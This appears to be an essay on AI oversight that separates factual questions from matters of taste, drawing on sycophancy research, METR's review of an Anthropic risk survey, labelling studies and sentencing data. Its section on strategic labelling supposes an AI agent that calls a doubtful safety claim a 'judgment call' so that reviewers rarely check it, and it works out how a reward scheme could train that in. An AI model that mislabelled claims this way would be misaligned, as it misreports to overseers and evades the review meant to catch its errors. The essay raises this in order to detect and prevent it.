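A writer who mistakes a factual dispute for a difference of values will usually try to be fair to both sides. The result is false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. It often comes from a journalist's sincere wish to avoid bias.

Neutral coverage can give some viewpoints more space than others. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which uses AI judges to compare the political neutrality of the two online encyclopedias, gives the judges a definition based on Wikipedia's policy. A neutral article presents significant viewpoints in proportion, distinguishes facts from opinions and avoids exaggerating fringe views. An overseer could use much the same definition for a chatbot, but would have to specify what the viewpoints should be in proportion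 to, because a view can be popular with the public and have almost no support among people who have studied the question.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models would retreat into false balance when a user distrusted science, and none did. The Llama model instead used phrases asserting a scientific consensus roughly three times as often when the user was sceptical. That is reassuring, at least for these three models, but repeating that scientists agree may not help someone who wants to know why. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 3, and its scores barely changed, so an overseer with a coarse rubric would have missed the shift.

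Models have been more likely to defer when a user proposes a specific wrong answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 research in which a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a mistaken belief 64% of the time on average. The usual explanation is that training on human approval teaches models to please people. If so, a model that agrees is treating the user's belief as a preference to satisfy.

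*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) offers a different explanation. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model could answer correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. All four models they tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, were more likely to switch to that answer when the sentence attributed it to a credible source, such as an expert, than when it presented the answer as the user's belief. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. These models therefore seem to treat the user's belief as evidence and give it too much weight.

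The false claim survives under either explanation, but the remedy is different. A model that gives weak evidence too much weight has to learn to weigh evidence better. Training it to resist the user may only make it stubborn. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers to match a suggestion, using a set of questions in which half the suggestions were correct:

| | Suggestion from the user | Suggestion from a trusted source |
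|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it hardly distinguished between an unsupported opinion and a trusted source, and it often ignored corrections it should have accepted. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything, although it gave the trusted source more weight. Instructions against sycophancy lowered acceptance of both unsupported opinions and valid corrections. Disabling a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models also made those models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

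An overseer should ask each test question in three versions: on its own, with a user's unsupported wrong belief, and with good evidence that the model's first answer was wrong. The model's answer should stay the same in the second version and change in the third.

A model can also abandon a fact without endorsing the user's mistake. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) has models answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and compares their answers before and after the user states a false belief. It counts moves from the correct answer to "uncertain" separately from moves to the wrong answer. An intervention that turns 30 wrong agreements into 30 answers of "uncertain" eliminates open agreement but restores no correct answers. A rise in "uncertain" or "it depends" on questions with known answers is a sign that the model has started treating facts as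 matters of opinion.

### Safety findings based on opinion

Developers can make the same mistake about their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. An important part of the argument was that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Whether it could is a matter of fact, but the model already scored near the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

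METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer.

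Five participants first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but warned that following up only on answers that implied more risk could bias the result.

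METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show it. METR relied heavily instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. An overseer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed this weakness in the evidence, and the next survey might be wrong about a more capable model.

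Staff opinions are still evidence, especially from people who use the model every day. The overseer should treat them as measurements of a fact and ask how accurate they are. METR recommends surveying more people, wording the question neutrally, and either adding an answer option for very low probabilities or letting staff give any percentage. Recording the percentages would also let the company compare them with what later happened. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 also draws on outside evidence, and says that METR's external testing was consistent with Anthropic's low estimate of this risk.

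A safety estimate can be uncertain without being a matter of taste. Bowkis and colleagues' point about hard-to-supervise tasks applies to these estimates, because reviewers who share a blind spot can agree on a wrong one. If two experts put the chance of a dangerous failure at 1% and 20%, the overseer should find out which evidence or assumption explains the difference. How large a chance to accept is a separate question for whoever is entitled to decide it.

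### Matters of taste treated as facts

A majority vote can make a preference look like a fact. Suppose six of ten raters find a joke offensive and the dataset stores only the label "offensive". A model trained on that label gets no information about the four raters who disagreed. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, warns that this practice hides minority perspectives on subjective questions such as toxicity.

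*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured what choosing a single winning answer leaves out. Twenty people in Malaysia judged chatbot answers to questions based on local online discussions. Each question had three answers and three raters, who could accept as many answers as they liked. On 85 of the 107 questions, or 79%, two or more raters accepted at least two of the same answers, so choosing one winner would discard the others. The answer in the third position won on only 14 questions, although most raters accepted it on 73.

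Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each rater had accepted each answer independently with that probability, two or more answers would have won majority support on about 80% of questions, close to the 79% observed. The result shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which is reason enough not to store only one, but it doesn't show that different answers appeal to different cultural groups. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that, though a study of 20 people can't show how common such differences are.

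One of Chua and colleagues' examples, the year of Malaysia's independence, belongs in another class. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963 when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Two people who give different years may know the same history. Explaining both dates would serve them better than taking a vote or treating the year as a matter of taste.

Keeping only the majority's labels in a dataset excludes some groups' views more than others'. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models the rules that different groups seem to follow when they call an AI's output unsafe. Rules learned from majority labels were closer to those of the larger groups in the sample, including women and white people. A model trained on those labels would not learn that some other groups considered certain examples harmful.

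The researchers suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules. This can restore a missed warning, but it can only make the system call more examples unsafe, so it can't help a minority that thinks the majority is too strict, such as a group whose ordinary slang the majority regards as abusive. An overseer who keeps every rater's original judgment can look for both kinds of disagreement.

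### How training turns a lead into a monopoly

Training can narrow a model's answers even when no rater makes a mistake. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55% support, education and training 20%, a universal basic income 15%, and lower taxes on the wealthy 10%. A model that chooses the minimum wage 99% of the time would misrepresent that range of views.

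Preference training can produce exactly this result. The best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the original model is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for changing. Suppose the original model already gives the four answers in the survey's proportions, and raters choose between any two of them in the same proportions. The reward that fits their choices is the logarithm of each answer's share, $p(y)$, which gives

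$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

The minimum wage rises from 55% of the model's answers to 81% with $\beta = 1$, and to 99% with $\beta = 0.25$. Better data or a more accurate AI judge wouldn't help, because the reward model in this example has already learned the raters' choices perfectly. The problem is that training treats an answer's popularity as its quality and maximises it. A developer who wants the model to reflect the survey has to change the training objective, for instance by rewarding a suitable mix of answers.

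*MillStone* (2025) found signs of a similar narrowing when it asked nine models about contested public issues. On 26 issues, about a quarter of the total, the models gave nearly identical distributions of answers, and on 21 of those almost every answer took the same side. Agreement alone doesn't prove misclassification, because the evidence on some issues may favour one side. To judge whether it does, the overseer first has to separate the factual parts of the question from the parts that are matters of taste. For example, whether the US should keep the penny, one of the test questions, depends partly on what a penny costs to make and partly on how much people value having one.

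Sometimes the form of the question causes the error. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) told models to answer yes or no, and on most topics they almost always did. On matters of opinion, they tended to choose arguments that supported their answer and ignore the rest, but on abortion and LGBT rights they often gave a more balanced reply despite the instruction. An overseer who reads only the yes or no would mistake compliance with the format for a belief that the question has one right answer.

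To find matters of taste that have been misclassified as fact, the overseer can look for criteria that count only one style or ranking of values as correct, then ask what evidence would show that the alternative is wrong. If nobody can name any, the criterion is probably a matter of taste. The remedy is to record how many raters accepted each answer and why, and to stop penalising answers merely because they came second.

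### Choosing the label with the lighter review

In strategic labelling, the person or system making a judgment benefits from how it is classified, whereas the mistakes above can happen without anyone gaining from them. US federal judges could do this under the Sentencing Guidelines, which gave them two ways to change a sentence.

A judge could adjust the offence level by finding certain facts. A "minor" role in the crime lowered it by two levels, and a "minimal" role by four. Each level changed the recommended minimum sentence by roughly 10–15%. Appeal courts reviewed these findings only for clear error. The judge could also depart from the recommended range, but only after concluding, as a matter of law, that the Guidelines had not adequately accounted for the circumstances. Appeal courts examined departures more closely.

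Schanzenbach and Tiller (2005), in *Strategic Judging Under the United States Sentencing Guidelines*, predicted that judges would use factual adjustments freely, but would be more careful with departures if the appeal court leaned towards the other party. They tested this on about 365,000 sentences from 1992 to 2001. Because the records did not name the judges, the researchers compared sentences within each district as the share of Democratic appointees on its bench changed. They also recorded which party had appointed most of the judges on the appeal court above.

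One study of sentencing estimated that a bench made up entirely of Democratic appointees would give sentences about seven months shorter than an all-Republican one for violent, theft and drug crimes, for which the average sentence was 70 months. This gap appeared among cases that started at the same offence level. Among cases with the same *final* level, after the judges had made their factual adjustments, there was no statistically significant partisan difference. Much of the difference between the two parties' appointees had apparently entered through their findings of fact.

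The party of the appeal court made no significant difference to these adjustments, but it did affect the size of departures. Under a mostly Democratic appeal court, an all-Democratic bench gave departures that took about 6.6 months more off the sentence, excluding reductions that prosecutors had requested for offenders who cooperated. Without that alignment, there was no clear partisan difference. The researchers found no significant effect of alignment on how often judges granted departures.

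The contrast between the two tools is less certain than this summary suggests. In cases without departures, the estimated effect of a friendly appeal court on sentences was 5.3 months, with a standard error of 3.6. That estimate is too imprecise to show an effect or to rule out one as large as the effect on departures. Because the comparison is between whole districts, other changes that happened at the same time as new appointments could also have affected the results. Fischman and Schanzenbach later found that stricter review narrowed the gap between judges, which supports the broader idea that judges respond to the risk of reversal.

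The label "fact" brought the judges lighter review, whereas an AI whose preferences are checked only occasionally would get lighter review from the label "taste". For example, an agent that is unsure whether a software update will delete customer records could report that the update's safety is "a judgment call". If its overseer sends judgment calls to a queue where only a few are checked, no one may ever test the claim.

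Training could encourage this. Suppose a model earns +1 when its claim stands and −1 when a reviewer overturns it. Reviewers check every claim labelled as fact but only one in 20 labelled as taste, and they catch 60% of the errors in the claims they check.

| Chance that the claim is wrong | Average reward if labelled fact | Average reward if labelled taste |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.97 |

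Labelling a claim a matter of taste raises its expected reward much more when the claim is doubtful than when it is almost certainly right. Training would therefore push the model hardest to use the taste label on the claims that most need checking. This could happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever phrasing earns more reward.

This is an inference from parts that researchers have observed separately. Schanzenbach and Tiller found a pattern consistent with judges using the tool that appeal courts were less likely to disturb, and Kenton and colleagues saw a critic learn to write longer and longer objections because its judge favoured length. Neither study shows an AI relabelling facts to avoid scrutiny. Shapira and colleagues' comparison with a private grader gives some evidence against the idea that models adapt factual answers to their audience,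 but it changed only what the models were told about the audience and did not train them with lighter review for one kind of answer.

A developer could test the inference directly by training two copies of a model on claims with known answers. It would check all of the first copy's claims at the same rate, but check the second copy's claims less often when that copy called them matters of taste. If the second copy used that label more, especially on claims it got wrong, the developer would have found strategic labelling. In a deployed system, an overseer can mix in factual questions with known answers and count how often the AI calls them judgment calls. A sudden rise after a change in the review rules would be a warning sign of the same behaviour.

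The simplest protection is for the overseer to classify the question before the AI answers. If the AI has to label its own claims, reviewers should take a random sample of those it labels as taste and check them as though they were factual. A larger penalty could also remove the incentive to mislabel, but if reviewers check only one in 20 of these claims, the penalty for a false claim labelled as taste would have to be 20 times the ordinary one. Such rare and severe penalties would make training erratic, so it is probably better to check more often.

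### Government rules on truth and neutrality

A July 2025 executive order sets separate principles for facts and values in the language models the US government buys. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers to factual questions and an acknowledgement of uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

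*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), says that truth-seeking and neutrality matter to different degrees in different uses. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, it expects truth-seeking to be more relevant. Agencies can also ask AI companies for the standing instructions they give their models on questions where information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". That wording usefully separates missing evidence from differences in interpretation, because the two call for different answers.

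The rules don't specify which principle applies to a disputed statement. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an "ideological dogma". OMB's summary of the principle omits the example. Some questions about DEI are factual, such as whether a mentoring scheme raised promotion rates. Others depend partly on values, such as whether an employer should pursue equal promotion rates. Calling the whole subject a dogma could lead a model to withhold evidence about the scheme, while calling it settled would hide the value judgment in choosing the goal.

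Technology companies have also objected to wording in a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA's revised clause mostly drops the term, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must still make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty.

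However, the GSA clause lets the government test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend their use at any time. A company could meet the duty to be factual and still fail a neutrality test whose criteria the government chooses. The Pentagon kept both principles in its October 2026 guidance and supplied template contract language for applying them. Two parts of the same government therefore draw the line differently in their contracts.

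One common test of neutrality uses pairs of prompts from opposite political sides. OMB allows agencies to request the results of such tests from AI companies. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses these pairs to compare the tone and helpfulness of a model's answers to each side. It reports that training models for consistency substantially reduced both biases while preserving overall helpfulness.

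Symmetry tests work best when the two requests differ only in the values they favour, such as speeches for and against a wealth tax. They can give badly wrong results when one request contains a false claim. A model that argued with equal conviction that vaccines cause autism and that they don't would score well for symmetry despite showing false balance. The overseer should first sort the pairs by whether they include a factual claim, and judge accuracy before symmetry in those that do.

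Some researchers doubt that full neutrality is possible. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) argues that giving every opinion equal room could conflict with constitutions or human rights. It recommends that developers document their training data so others can trace a model's political behaviour to its source. Documentation is worth requiring whether or not neutrality is possible, because people can't dispute a choice they don't know about, but it doesn't settle which choices a developer was entitled to make.

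### What each mistake costs

We can use the invented batch of AI judgments from the earlier examples to calculate the cost of both kinds of misclassification, including the cost of review and the expected losses from errors.

| | Cost if classified correctly | Cost if misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hard-to-check claims | $10,000, with every claim reviewed | $15,000, with none reviewed |
| 200 preference judgments | $600, with none reviewed | $5,120, with all sent to a panel |

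For the hard-to-check claims, 6,000 of the 10,000 dollars comes from missed errors and 4,000 from checking. For the preference judgments, panels cost 5,000 dollars and prevent only 480 dollars in losses. The table omits the small random sample that the overseer should still take from the preference judgments.

The totals are similar, but misclassifying a hard-to-check claim costs 50 dollars on average, compared with about 23 dollars for a preference judgment. The 50-dollar figure depends on good reviewers. If they overturn 5% of the correct claims, as in the earlier example, review loses most of its advantage. The table also leaves out the harm to people whose preferred answers disappear when training treats the majority's taste as correct.

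An overseer who is unsure of the class can apply the cost rule with one more number, $q$, the chance that the question is a matter of fact. Reviewing a hard-to-check claim in the batch saves 90 dollars on average and costs 40. If factual review achieves nothing on a matter of taste, it is worthwhile when

$$90q > 40$$

or when $q$ is above about 44%. At even odds, the overseer should therefore check. This leans towards treating doubtful questions as facts, and there is another reason to lean that way. A wasted check shows up in the budget, and the overseer can stop doing it. An unchecked false claim may leave no trace, and the AI can repeat it in thousands of cases.

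When it is unclear whether a question is one of fact or taste, the overseer should look for evidence that would settle it, and keep every answer that reasonable raters accept until the evidence rules it out. This avoids much of the damage from misclassifying the question either way. In a dispute about whether a chatbot's warning is too cautious, for example, the overseer would look up how often the harm occurs and meanwhile leave both versions of the warning in use.

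A large potential loss can justify a review even when the question is unlikely to be factual. If an error would cost 10,000 dollars instead of 1,000, a review saves ten times as much, so a 5% chance that the question is factual is enough to justify it. High stakes can also justify a panel for a question that is clearly one of taste. In the batch, a panel saves more than it costs when an improper choice would cost more than about 1,040 dollars.

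When the possible harm is severe and irreversible, keeping several answers open is no longer safe. A developer has to either release a model or hold it back, even while experts disagree about whether it is dangerous. The developer should act as though the model is dangerous until there is evidence to the contrary, even if some of the disagreement turns out to be about values.
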